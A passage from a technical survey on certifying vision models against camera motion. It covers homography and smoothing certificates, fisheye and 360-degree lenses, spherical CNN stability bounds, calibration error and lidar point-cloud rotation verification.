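The denominator is zero when tan ψ = f/a. At that angle the pixel's ray is parallel to the old image plane, so the sampling point goes off to infinity. In the tests by Durand and colleagues, this happened only at angles between 72° and 90°, far outside the ranges they wanted to certify. A limit of 72° means the rays of the outermost pixels were 18° from the centre of the view. With a lens that covers 60° to either side, the limit would be 30°.

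The verifier also needs a Lipschitz constant for each pixel curve. If the pixel looks at an angle φ from the camera's axis, the horizontal formula simplifies to $u_0 = x_c + f\tan(\varphi+\psi)$, so the sampling point moves at a speed of

$$\frac{f}{\cos^2(\varphi+\psi)} .$$

This speed is lowest where φ + ψ = 0 and rises on both sides, so within a small range of angles it is highest at one end. The vertical speed also peaks at an end. Durand and colleagues evaluate both formulas at the ends of the range, and they also evaluate the horizontal formula at the interior angle where its derivative is zero. They multiply each speed by the steepest brightness change in that direction and add the slope of the fitted line.

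The remaining steps are the same as for a rotated picture. Two lines bound each pixel curve from above and two from below, and the complete verifier VENUS then checks the network.

A 1° camera turn is much easier to certify on a small benchmark image than on a full camera frame. If MNIST digits span the 36° implied by the 72° limit, the turn moves them by about 0.75 pixel. In a camera with f = 1,000, it moves the picture by more than 17 pixels. Each pixel curve can bend whenever its sampling point enters a new grid cell, so a larger shift can produce more bends.

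### How many images pass

Durand and colleagues tested networks from an annual verification competition on 100 images from each of three collections. The third collection, GTSRB, contains German traffic signs. The table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly and that VENUS verified over the whole range without splitting the input.

| Camera motion | Range | MNIST (%) | CIFAR10 (%) | Traffic signs (%) |
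|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 0° to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 0° to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (left or right) | 0° to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The zeros for traffic signs do not mean that motion causes every sign to be mislabeled. VENUS timed out on 180 runs, 178 of them on traffic signs. There were 600 sign runs if every motion was tried on every image. Durand and colleagues do not break the timeouts down by motion, so it is unclear how many of the 100 yaw cases VENUS left undecided. A violation that VENUS reported may also have been a false alarm caused by loose bounds. Showing a real failure requires finding an angle at which the network gives the wrong label.

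The translation rows have a different problem, because the published formulas assume a level camera above flat ground. Under that assumption, a sideways movement shears the picture, so pixels below the horizon slide one way and pixels above it slide the other. No point on the ground can appear above the horizon, so half of each picture changes in a way that no real ground would. An upright traffic sign facing the camera would shift without shearing. We can therefore learn little from the translation rows about driving past a sign.

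On MNIST, the verified share fell quickly as the yaw range grew:

| Largest yaw | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (%) | 76 | 68 | 57 | 41 | 25 | 0 |

Looser bounds explain part of this drop, and Durand and colleagues cite input splitting as the usual remedy. But a 10° turn would also shift the digit by about 7.6 pixels. MNIST digits have a margin of only about 4 pixels, so part of the digit may leave the frame, and no verifier can compensate for the missing part.

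The most realistic test concerned the runway classifier, whose output would help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or go around. Only 16% of its test images received a certificate for translations of 10 cm, and only 1% for rotations of 1°. The translation figure is more surprising because, if the runway is 500 m away and f is 1,000 pixels, moving 10 cm sideways shifts it by only 0.2 pixel. Either the network is very sensitive to slight resampling or the bounds are too loose even for such small movements. Durand and colleagues see the result as a reason to develop training methods for camera motion.

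### Checking the assumptions

A homography certificate applies to a real camera only if the user knows the lens distortion and removes it before applying the formulas. For a pure rotation, the camera must also turn about its own optical centre, which a camera on a vehicle rarely does. If an aircraft yaws by 1° about a point 10 m behind the camera, the camera also moves sideways by about 17 cm.

Whether such a movement matters depends on the depths in view. Suppose the certificate assumes a plane at distance $Z_1$ facing the camera, but some object is at distance $Z_2$. After a sideways movement t, the formula misplaces the object by

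$$f\,|t|\,\Big|\frac{1}{Z_1}-\frac{1}{Z_2}\Big| \text{ pixels}.$$

For a 10 cm camera movement with f = 1,000, a house 40 m away is misplaced by 2.5 pixels if the plane is a sign at 20 m. If the plane is at 500 m and the object at 400 m, the error is 0.05 pixel. The certificate does not cover even the smaller error, so a rigorous argument would need to add an allowance for it. The formula also does not account for surfaces that come into view from behind an object.

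Padding is another assumption to check. In the benchmark images, a 5° turn brings into view a new strip about a seventh of the picture wide, which the software has to fill with invented pixels. On CIFAR10, Durand and colleagues verified 34% of images for yaw of up to 2.5° with black padding and 42% with padding that mirrored the adjacent content. At 5° the figures were 7% and 9%. For traffic signs, mirrored padding did not change the results. Neither kind of padding shows what the real camera would see. For pure rotation, a user could avoid the problem by taking a wider photograph and giving the network only the central part, so that real pixels fill the strip.

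### Voting over camera positions

If the scene is neither flat nor distant, the verifier needs a description of its shape. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a dense point cloud, a list of coloured points covering every surface in the scene. For any camera position, a program projects all the points into the picture and keeps the nearest where several land on the same pixel. This handles hidden and newly revealed surfaces automatically.

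The method then applies randomised smoothing to the camera's position, rendering the scene from many randomly shifted positions and taking a vote over the base network's predictions. For motion along or about one axis, the label is certified not to change within the standard smoothing radius, measured in centimetres or degrees. The program renders every view directly from the points, so moving 3 cm and then 4 cm gives exactly the same picture as moving 7 cm. This avoids the composition problem that affects rotated pictures.

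Hu and colleagues built a simulated dataset called MetaRoom, with 20 objects on a table in an otherwise empty room, and tested 120 views from 2.8 m away. The results table is for a ResNet-50 trained on randomly moved views, with 1,000 votes per image and 99% confidence.

| Camera motion | Range | Accuracy without motion (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or back | ±10 cm | 86.7 | 81.7 |
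| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7 | 70.8 |
| Vertical | ±5 cm | 94.2 | 89.2 |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0 | 88.3 |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2 | 96.7 |

Except for sideways movement, these rates are well above those for homographies, but the task is easier. The network was trained on similar motions, the rooms contain little besides the object, and the motions have small effects. For example, moving 10 cm closer to an object 2.8 m away enlarges it by less than 4%. Without training on moved views, the certified share for yaw fell to 71.7%.

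The voting classifier is also hard to use outside a simulation. A program can add pixel noise to any photograph, but it can't produce the view from 5 cm to the left without a model of the scene. The alternative is to move the camera, which Hu and colleagues did with a robot arm, taking a vote over ten positions for each decision. The vote improved worst-case accuracy over ten tested motions on every axis, for example from 76.3% to 78.9% for sideways movement. They did not compute certificates for the arm.

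### Fewer views, looser guarantees

A later method, from *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), avoids sampling camera positions for the vote. It renders views at fixed small steps along the motion and adds pixel noise to each, much as TSS covers a rotation with small balls. The steps must be short enough that every pixel in an intermediate picture has the value it has in one of the two neighbouring views. The squared distances from that picture to the two views then add up to D², where D is the distance between the views. The picture is therefore within D/√2 of at least one view, so a certified radius larger than this around every view covers the whole motion.

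The paper's abstract reports "approximately 80% certified accuracy" using 30% of the projected frames. The 80% is relative to the accuracy of camera-motion smoothing with the same base networks, not the share of images certified. For motion of up to 10 mm along the depth axis, the method certified 39.2% of images, compared with 49.1% for smoothing. At 20 mm, it certified 30.0%, compared with 47.5%. The method used 3,500 rendered views instead of 10,000. But if each view gets 10,000 noisy copies, as the set-up suggests, one certificate takes 35 million runs of the network.

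A variant needs only the points visible in one frame, which a depth camera can supply. But it assumes that any point missing from that frame always stays behind a visible point that projects close to it. An object emerging from behind a doorway could break this assumption. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their rendering may differ from real imaging and that they did not validate the method outdoors or in the real world.

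### Deterministic bounds for a known scene

Because smoothing can occasionally issue a false certificate, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) extends deterministic verification to camera motion using a dense point cloud. The motions used to test such verifiers are still tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on MetaRoom, with 32×56-pixel images and motions such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025°. The smoothing method's forward range was 10,000 times larger than 0.01 mm.

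Better scene models may help proofs cover camera motion. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) represents a scene as coloured, partly transparent blobs called Gaussian splats, which software can learn from ordinary photographs. The paper's program, AbstractSplat, takes a continuous range of camera positions and angles and computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's colour.

Occlusion is a major reason these bounds are loose. Rendering normally sorts the blobs by depth, but over a range of camera positions, several blobs could each be the nearest. Allowing every possible order can make the upper bound white even if no real view contains white. AbstractSplat instead checks, for each pair of blobs, whether one can be in front of the other, and bounds each blob's contribution separately. It handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. A verifier could use its bounds as input,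 although separate ranges for each pixel don't capture how neighbouring pixels vary together. The resulting certificate would cover only the blob model, so the difference between the model and the real scene would need its own bound.

Blending a few sample pictures is a simpler approach, but it doesn't cover camera motion. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) certifies a system that locates parked aircraft. The certificate covers every weighted average of chosen pictures, which works well for changes in brightness. But if the pictures come from two camera positions, their average shows two faint copies of every edge, while the real view from halfway between shows one sharp edge.

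If the target's geometry is known, one can also reason from the image back to the camera. Given a black-and-white image of the target and a limit on image noise, *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes a set of camera positions and angles that must contain the true one. The method can therefore support a landing system without proving anything about how a classifier responds to motion.

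### Robot policies under small camera offsets

For a robot, a change in the camera's position matters mainly because it changes the robot's actions. Cameras fixed near a robot arm drift as mounts shift and parts warm up. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far such an offset can change the commands of a policy, the network that turns pictures into movements. It considers offsets of up to 1° about each of three axes and 1 mm along each.

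Bounding a large image network over all these offsets would give limits too loose to be useful, so Huang and colleagues split the policy into two parts. A fixed image encoder compresses each picture to 32 numbers, and a small network converts them into the next ten steps of movement. Huang and colleagues measure how much sampled offsets change the 32 numbers and draw a box of that size around them. Training then penalises the range of commands that the small network can produce from inputs in the box.

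The guarantee comes from a separate statistical step called conformal calibration. For a simulated task of putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, Huang and colleagues drew one random camera offset for each of 200 starting situations. For each situation, they recorded the largest change in any movement command over 16 stored moments. The 199th smallest of these 200 values is the 99% radius. If a new start and offset are drawn from the same distributions, the largest change has at least a 99% probability of staying within this radius.

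Over three training runs, the median radius, in the robot's command units, was 0.191 with ordinary training and 0.111 with the new method. On 100 held-out starts, the radius held in 99% to 100% of cases. Training against attacks gave a median radius of 0.138, but one of its three policies no longer performed the task reliably enough.

The 99% is an average over starts and offsets, so it can hold even if some rare offsets always cause large changes. For example, all six offsets fall in the top tenth of their ranges about once in a million draws, and the policy could fail in every such case without violating the guarantee. The stored moments also come from runs with a correctly placed camera. With a shifted camera, small changes in the commands could add up and take the robot into situations that the calibration didn't include. Huang and colleagues note that a deterministic map from camera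 offsets to the encoder's 32 numbers would move the method towards an end-to-end guarantee.

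## Do the guarantees extend to fisheye and 360-degree cameras?

The homography certificates cover only pictures from which software has already removed the lens distortion. A fisheye or 360-degree picture bends the scene in a fixed, known way, so the same object has a different shape at the centre and at the edge of the frame. This mainly affects how to design the network. There is also some uncertainty about the exact distortion, because calibration leaves an error and lenses change with age. That error could take any value in a range, so it calls for a certificate.

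### How wide lenses bend a picture

In an ideal pinhole camera with focal length f, a ray at angle θ to the lens axis lands at a distance fr from the image centre, where r = tan θ. Real lenses deviate from this, and the simplest radial lens model corrects it with one constant:

$$r_d = r\,(1 + k_1 r^2).$$

The ray then lands at distance $f r_d$. A negative $k_1$ pulls the edges inwards, as most wide lenses do. More accurate models add higher powers of r. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SC-OmniGS* that such models assume the distortion is the same in every direction around the centre.

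This formula can't describe a true fisheye lens, which covers 90° or more from its axis, because tan θ grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. With $k_1$ = −0.3, the formula breaks down at 46.5°, where $r_d$ stops increasing and then falls, so two different rays would land on the same pixel. Fisheye models therefore use the angle itself, and the simplest is $r_d$ = θ.

For a turning camera, the fisheye formula is more convenient than the pinhole one. The pinhole speed f/cos²θ is 4f at 60° and infinite at 90°. In an ideal fisheye image, the sampling point's speed is at most fθ/sin θ, which is 1.2f at 60° and 1.57f at 90°. A verifier for fisheye rotations would need new formulas for its pixel curves, but the sampling points would not go to infinity at the edge of the view.

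A 360-degree camera usually combines several lenses. The cheap and popular type has two fisheye lenses facing opposite ways, each covering more than 180°, and software stitches their pictures together (Ai, Cao and colleagues, 2022, *Deep Learning for Omnidirectional Vision*). Most camera models still have blind spots at the top and bottom.

The usual storage format is the equirectangular image, a rectangle whose axes are longitude λ and latitude φ. For a picture W pixels wide and H high, with angles in radians, a direction lands at

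$$u = \frac{W}{2\pi}\,\lambda + \frac{W}{2}, \qquad v = \frac{H}{\pi}\,\varphi + \frac{H}{2}.$$

Every row of an equirectangular image has W pixels, but the circle of latitude it depicts shrinks in proportion to cos φ, where φ is the latitude. The format therefore stretches objects horizontally by 1/cos φ, which is 2 at 60° and about 5.8 at 80°. The two caps beyond 80° cover 1.5% of the sphere but fill 11% of the image.

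A flattened 360-degree image distorts a door at eye level and a hatch in the ceiling very differently, yet an ordinary filter processes both. The image's left and right borders also cut through a scene that is continuous. *SpherePHD* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2018) shows a car split by this cut, which a detector counts as two cars.

### Why the planar bounds fail at the poles

Turning a level 360-degree camera left or right slides the picture sideways, and whatever leaves at one border enters at the other. Tilting the camera is much harder to handle. Suppose it tilts by 5°, and a point on the ceiling at latitude 87° lies in the plane of the tilt. The point passes over the pole and ends up at latitude 88° on the far side. It moves only 5° across the sphere, but its longitude changes by 180°, so in a picture of 2,048×1,024 pixels it jumps 1,024 pixels, half the width.

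Adjacent pixels can land on opposite sides of the pole, so their displacements can differ by about 1,024 pixels. Mallat's theorem allows a difference of at most half a pixel. The displacement term of the bound is also large, because making it small would require an averaging window much wider than half the picture, which is too wide to be useful. Yet the scene has hardly changed, and all the pixels in the top row show nearly the same spot on the ceiling.

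The trouble starts well before the pole. For a small tilt of ε radians, the change in position is approximately

$$\Delta\lambda \approx \varepsilon\tan\varphi\,\sin\lambda, \qquad \Delta\varphi \approx \varepsilon\cos\lambda,$$

and its steepest gradient at latitude φ is about ε/cos²φ. For a 5° tilt this is 0.09 at the equator, as for a flat picture that rotates by 5°. It reaches 0.35 at 60° and the theorem's limit of 1/2 at about 65°. The rows beyond 65° make up 28% of the picture and 9% of the sphere. Cropping them would bring the gradient within the limit, but the tilt would then move parts of the scene in and out of the frame.

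Networks trained on level pictures also lose accuracy in practice when the pictures are tilted. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SGAT4PASS*, tested segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, on panoramas of building interiors. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the area the two cover together, then averages over the classes. A leading network scored 53.6% on level pictures, about 49.4% after a 5° pitch or roll, and 47.2% after both. A quarter turn to the side made no difference. Their own network, trained on rotated panoramas and adapted to the sphere's geometry, scored between 55.5% and 56.4% in all 16 combinations of rotations they list.

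### Filters that live on the sphere

Tilting the camera rotates the image on the sphere, and no point moves by more than the tilt angle. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) explains that spherical convolution rotates a filter over the sphere instead of shifting it across a flat image. Researchers have built several versions of spherical convolution, which differ in the rotations to which they are exactly equivariant.

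The harmonic approach represents the picture as a sum of spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart to the waves of the Fourier transform. Each harmonic has a degree, which measures how fine its pattern is. Rotating the sphere mixes only harmonics of the same degree, and a filter that looks the same in every direction multiplies all harmonics of one degree by the same number. Filtering and rotating therefore give the same result in either order. This is exact for pictures with limited detail, but the activation then creates finer patterns than the grid can hold, so the results no longer match exactly.

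Direction-sensitive harmonic filters exist, but they are slow. *OSLO* (Mahmoudian Bidgoli, Azevedo and colleagues, 2021) reports that their running time is proportional to N^1.5 or N² for a picture of N pixels, while ordinary convolution takes time proportional to N. For a 2,048×1,024 picture, N^1.5 is about 1,400 times N.

Graph methods treat each pixel as a node connected to its neighbours. *Graph-Based Classification of Omnidirectional Images* (Khasanova and Frossard, 2017) gives each connection a weight of one over the distance between the two points, so that a filter responds similarly, but not identically, to the same pattern at the equator and higher up. The method is fast, but each filter uses a single weight for all neighbours the same number of steps away, so it can't distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one.

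A third approach keeps ordinary square filters but changes where they sample the picture. At each latitude, the program places the filter on a plane that touches the sphere and projects its sampling points back into the stored picture. Near a pole, the points of even a small filter spread over many columns. In *360DVO*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) use such filters to track a moving 360-degree camera. *Corners for Layout* (2019) introduced *EquiConvs*, which instead define the filter as a patch on the sphere with a fixed angular size. *Adapting CNNs for Fisheye Cameras without Retraining* (2024) adjusts convolutions to the camera in networks already trained on ordinary photographs.

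These filters stay aligned with north, so turning the camera sideways by a whole number of columns shifts the features exactly, but tilting it does not. If the camera pitches by 5°, an object off to its side stays almost where it was but rotates by 5° relative to the filter. The network has to handle that rotation as it would in a flat picture. Mahmoudian Bidgoli and colleagues call their north-aligned filters rotation-equivariant, which is true in the limited sense of sideways turns, and they note that 360-degree pictures are usually level.

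| Approach | Direction-sensitive filters | Rotations respected exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | Yes, but slow | All, for limited detail and before the activation |
| Graph | No | None in general on a pixel grid |
| Icosahedral grid | Yes | At most the icosahedron's own 60 |
| Resampled on the tangent plane | Yes | Sideways turns by whole columns |

The icosahedral grid divides the 20 triangular faces of an icosahedron into smaller triangles, which gives pixels of nearly equal area. The smallest rotation that maps an icosahedron onto itself is 72°, so its exact symmetry doesn't help with a 5° tilt, just as the quarter-turn symmetry of a square grid doesn't.

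If the distortion is known, a verifier can handle any of these filters as easily as an ordinary one. The sampling positions and interpolation weights are then fixed numbers, so each layer is still an affine map followed by an activation.

### Approximate symmetry in current networks

In *SO3UFormer*, Zhu, Jiang and Fan (2026) measured how much exact symmetry matters. They trained networks on indoor panoramas tilted by up to 35°, then tested them on panoramas with further random rotations in three dimensions.

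| Network | Symmetry | mIoU, no further rotation (%) | mIoU, random rotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereUFormer | None | 67.5 | 25.3 |
| IcoCNN | Exact on its icosahedral grid | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| SO3UFormer | Approximate | 72.0 | 70.7 |

SphereUFormer works on the sphere but receives the latitude of every point as an input, so it learns that floors are at the bottom. Its score stayed at 67.1% under sideways turns but fell to 34.8% under pitch alone and 30.3% under roll alone. Removing the latitude input raised its score under random rotations from 25.3% to 64.7%. Working on the sphere thus gives little protection against pitch and roll if the network also receives latitude.

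But that knowledge is useful when the camera is level. When Zhu and colleagues trained only on upright images, SphereUFormer beat SO3UFormer by 1.8 points on upright tests. Under random rotations, SphereUFormer fell to 9.2%, while SO3UFormer lost less than one point.

SO3UFormer's operations depend on distances and angles between neighbouring points, which rotation preserves. Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the grid, which also causes error in flat networks. The test used 39 panoramas and averaged the results over ten random rotations in each of three runs, so it doesn't cover the worst case.

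Debnath, Damodaran and colleagues found in *AdapToPASS* (August 2026) that commonly used spherical transformers still degrade under rotations, scale changes and viewpoint shifts they were not trained on. Their own network did better on average.

### A stability theorem for spherical networks

Gao, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Spherical Convolutional Neural Networks*, extend the idea of a stability bound to the sphere. Their convolution of a signal x with a filter h is

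$$y(u) = \int h\big(r^{-1}u\big)\,x(r u_0)\,dr ,$$

where $u_0$ is the north pole and the integral runs over all rotations r of the sphere. Many rotations carry $u_0$ to the same point and differ only in how they spin the filter there. The integral averages over these spins, so the filter effectively depends only on distance, like the simplest harmonic filters.

The theorem concerns warps that are almost rotations. A warp τ moves each point u of the sphere to τ(u). Gao and colleagues first remove the rotation closest to τ. In the warp that remains, no point may move by more than ε radians, and the displacement in latitude and in longitude may change by at most ε per radian along its own axis. A pure rotation therefore has ε = 0. They also rotate one of the network's outputs to match the other as closely as possible before comparing them.

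The filters must also be limited. There has to be a constant $C_h$ such that no filter value exceeds $C_h$ and no filter changes by more than $C_h$ per radian. For a network with L layers, F features in each, and activations with Lipschitz constant $C_\sigma$, the theorem states that for ε ≤ 1/2,

$$\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\|_{SO(3)} \le 8\,C_h^L\,C_\sigma^L\,F^{L-1}\,\varepsilon\,\|x\| + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

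The subscript SO(3), the group of rotations, means that the comparison is made after the best rotation. $C_\sigma$ is 1 for ReLU. The factor $F^{L-1}$ arises because each feature sums F features from the previous layer, and the proof assumes that all their errors point in the same direction. The bounds are therefore much weaker for wider and deeper networks. Gao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off with expressive power.

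The proof has a flaw that matters to anyone relying on the constant. One step assumes that rotating a signal leaves its norm unchanged, but the norm gives equal weight to equal steps in latitude and longitude, as an equirectangular image does, so the same bright spot counts for more near a pole than at the equator. Weighting by true area would fix that step, but the later estimates would then need new proofs. When the proof calculates how the warp changes areas, it also leaves out how the displacement in latitude varies with longitude and how the displacement in longitude varies with latitude.

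Even as stated, the theorem covers only warps that leave both poles fixed once the best rotation has been removed. If the remaining warp moves a pole at all, the points just around that pole all end up at nearly the same longitude. Their displacement in longitude then changes by one radian per radian of original longitude, twice the permitted maximum.

The experiments used ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes. Gao and colleagues turned each shape into a spherical signal by recording the distance from its centre to its surface in every direction, on a 64×64 grid. An eight-layer network classified 86.4% of the shapes correctly, both unrotated and after rotations of 45°, 90° and 135°. Its output features changed by a root-mean-square error of at most 0.0027, whereas the continuous theory predicts no change.

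They then moved points along their circles of latitude. Accuracy fell to 86.3% when every other point moved by a random angle of up to 3°, and to 85.6% when the angle was up to 6°. The harshest warp, which moved one point in each block of three onto its neighbour, reduced it to 82.8%. Neighbouring columns are 5.6° apart, so the 3° warp can slightly exceed the theorem's gradient limit and the 6° warp can reach twice the limit. The network was therefore stable in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover, though only under random warps.

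### Does the spherical theorem yield a certificate?

Setting the flaws aside, we can put numbers into the bound. The eight layers of the tested network have 16, 16, 32, 32, 64, 64, 128 and 128 features. The widths that enter the proof multiply to 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. Suppose $C_h$ = 1 and, as in the digit example, the label is safe while the features move by less than 17% of the signal's length. The condition is then

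$$8 \cdot 2^{37}\,\varepsilon < 0.17,$$

which allows warps of about a hundred-billionth of a degree.

Taking $C_h$ = 1 is generous, because a filter that reaches 10° from its centre covers only 0.76% of the sphere and needs values above 130 to pass a uniform picture through unchanged. Smaller filters need larger values, and the bound contains the eighth power of $C_h$. Capping every filter at 0.04 would cancel the factor 2³⁷ and leave a certificate for warps of about 1.2°, if the margin stayed the same. But each filter could then pass on at most 4% of a uniform signal, so the margin would very probably collapse.

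The O(ε²) term is unspecified, but for a single filter the steps of the proof give $C_h$(10ε² + 4ε³)‖x‖, which is minor for small warps.

The exact symmetry is more promising than the bound. When a 360-degree camera turns about its optical centre, the whole sphere stays in view, apart from any blind spots, and no padding is needed. In the continuous theory, one evaluation of a spherical network that averages over all positions at the end would therefore certify every such turn, as with flat rotation-invariant networks. This argument still lacks a proven limit on the error from the grid, the activation and the resampling, small enough to compare with a margin. Gao and colleagues measured that error on their test shapes but did not bound it.

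### Certifying against calibration error

The second problem, an uncertain lens, occurs in every camera. *Deep Learning for Camera Calibration and Beyond* (2023) lists wear, temperature changes and collisions as causes of drift in calibrated values. *Camera calibration for the surround-view system* (2023) reports tests in which the focal lengths of a car's fisheye cameras were altered. One method had larger errors, which the paper attributes to its reliance on the sides of the picture, where a wrong lens value displaces pixels most. Monitoring helps only partly. The detector for miscalibrated sensors described in *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) missed some errors in the camera's internal values.

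As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal certificate for a fisheye or 360-degree network, by either deterministic verification or randomised smoothing. The closest method, by Durand and colleagues, is for pinhole cameras. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) mentions another system, NNLander-VeriF, which derives exact constraints on the picture from a continuous range of camera poses, but only for simple image transformations.

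The pixel-curve method would extend to calibration error without much new mathematics. What follows is a derivation, not a published result. Suppose software undistorts each raw frame before the network sees it. For an output pixel at radius r in direction e (a vector of length 1), it takes the value from the raw frame at

$$s(k_1) = c + f\,r\,(1 + k_1 r^2)\,e ,$$

where c is the image centre. As the assumed $k_1$ changes, the sampling point moves along a straight line at a speed of fr³. With f = 500 pixels and r = 1, an error of 0.01 in $k_1$ moves it by 5 pixels.

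With the same limit of √2 per pixel on the change in brightness as for rotation, the bound on the change over this range is 5√2 ≈ 7.07. The same subdivision rule then leaves an error of at most 7.07/(2N) with N equal parts, so about 350 subdivisions bound the pixel curve to within 0.01. The number depends strongly on the position in the frame:

| Angle from the lens axis | r | Shift for an error of 0.01 in $k_1$ (pixels) | Subdivisions for a bound within 0.01 |
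|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.27 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 30° | 0.58 | 1.0 | 69 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 5.0 | 354 |
| 60° | 1.73 | 26.0 | 1,838 |

As with rotation, enclosing the curve between straight lines can double these numbers. The range also has to be split before the network can be verified, because a curve that crosses five pixels is far from straight. Rotating handwritten digits through the one-degree intervals that worked for them moved the corners by about 0.35 pixel. Steps of that size would divide a 5-pixel shift into 15 intervals, which is few enough to verify for a small network.

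Handling several uncertain values at once is harder. If an error in the focal length also moves the sampling point by up to 5 pixels, the same accuracy requires about 700 subdivisions for each of the two values, or 500,000 combinations per pixel. These checks only interpolate pixels and don't run the network, but the number of intervals to verify also multiplies.

Such a certificate would have an advantage over those for rotation, because it would not require reconstructing an unseen original image, as individual guarantees for rotation do. The raw frame is what the sensor delivered, and each candidate $k_1$ resamples it only once. If the label stays the same over the whole range, the network would have given that label with the true $k_1$, provided that the lens obeys the model and its $k_1$ lies in the range.

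Randomised smoothing would benefit in the same way. The program could undistort the frame with many random values around the assumed $k_1$ and take a vote among the resulting predictions. Changing the assumed value by δ shifts all the random values by exactly δ, so the standard theorem applies without a correction for interpolation. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and 9,000 of 10,000 votes for the winner, the certificate would cover errors in $k_1$ of up to about 0.012.

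Both methods need a reliable range for $k_1$, which can be hard to get for very wide lenses. *Observation Quality Matters* (2026) reports that calibration succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials for 180° lenses, but in only 12% and 23% for two arrangements of 240° cameras. Giving the software the exact positions of the calibration targets lowered the 240° rates to 2% and 5%, so better target detection alone would not solve the problem.

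Manufacturers calibrate 360-degree cameras to hide the seams between stitched images, which leaves some distortion from each lens in the picture. Huang and colleagues explain that no well-established model describes this distortion, so they fit a flexible grid of corrections instead. A verifier would then have to cover errors in many grid values at once, the same difficulty that free-form deformation fields caused for smoothing.

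## What can be guaranteed for lidar?

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses. The usual type for cars spins a column of lasers through 360° and times each pulse's return. Each return gives one point in space, and a full scan is an unordered set of points called a point cloud. Some networks take the points' coordinates directly as input. Others take a range image, which has one row per laser and one column per direction, with the measured distance in each pixel. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025), for example, uses range images of 32 rows and 1,096 columns.

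Rotating a point set is much simpler than rotating a picture. A turn by θ about the vertical axis moves the point (x, y, z) to

$$(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta,\; z).$$

Rotating a point set requires no interpolation, so each new coordinate is a smooth function of the angle, without the bends of a pixel curve. This is why verifiers can certify rotations of 60° for point sets. The networks do not necessarily tolerate rotation by nature, however. In *RobustPointSet*, Asgari Taghanaki, Luo and colleagues (2020) trained PointNet, a standard network for point sets, on objects in fixed poses. It classified 89% of test objects correctly in those poses but only 9% after random rotations.

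### Enclosing the rotated points

Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for rotations and similar transformations of point sets. Like DeepG, it encloses each changing number between two lines, but it finds the lines with a single formula. Let p(θ) be one coordinate of a rotated point, and let t be the middle of an interval of angles that extends δ radians to either side. Taylor's theorem gives

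$$p(\theta) = p(t) + p'(t)\,(\theta-t) + \tfrac12\,p''(\xi)\,(\theta-t)^2$$

for some angle ξ in the interval. The first two terms form a line. 3DCertify bounds the last term by interval arithmetic and shifts the line up and down accordingly.

For a point at distance r from the axis, the last term is at most rδ²/2. Lorenz and colleagues scale every object to fit a sphere of radius 1 and use intervals 2° wide, so this error is at most 0.00015, or 0.3 mm for an object 2 m in radius. Without splitting the range into intervals, a range of ±60° would give an error of up to 0.55, more than half the radius.

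The formula is also fast. Enclosing 300,000 points took 0.1 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for a version of DeepG adapted to point sets.

The harder part is the network. PointNet applies the same small network to each point separately to compute 1,024 features. It keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, so the order of the points doesn't matter, and a few more layers then predict the class. Its code uses one-dimensional convolutions, but each filter covers a single point and doesn't combine neighbours, so PointNet is not a convolutional network in the usual sense.

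Taking the maximum over a whole cloud loses a lot of precision in a verifier. Suppose $x_1$ lies between −1 and 0.25, and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The standard verifier DeepPoly only records that their maximum is at most 1. 3DCertify finds the tighter bound

$$\max(x_1,x_2) \le 0.25 + 0.75\,x_2 ,$$

which falls to 0.25 when $x_2$ is 0 and so keeps the connection with the input. The exact calculation takes too long for thousands of values, so 3DCertify splits them into groups of up to ten, bounds each group's maximum, and repeats the process on the results.

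Lorenz and colleagues tested 100 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed shapes, with 64 points per object. For rotations within 60° about the vertical axis, they certified 95.7% of the objects that PointNet classified correctly. Using simple ranges for each coordinate, they certified only 54.3%. Their percentages all fit a total of 92 correctly classified objects, so 95.7% would be 88 objects.

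The certified share depends heavily on the number of points in the cloud and the number of rotation axes. For rotations within 3°, without splitting, it fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024. For rotations about all three axes, 3DCertify certified 58.7% within 5°. Covering ±60° about three axes in 2° steps would take 60³ = 216,000 proofs per object. A real lidar scan contains around 100,000 points and many objects.

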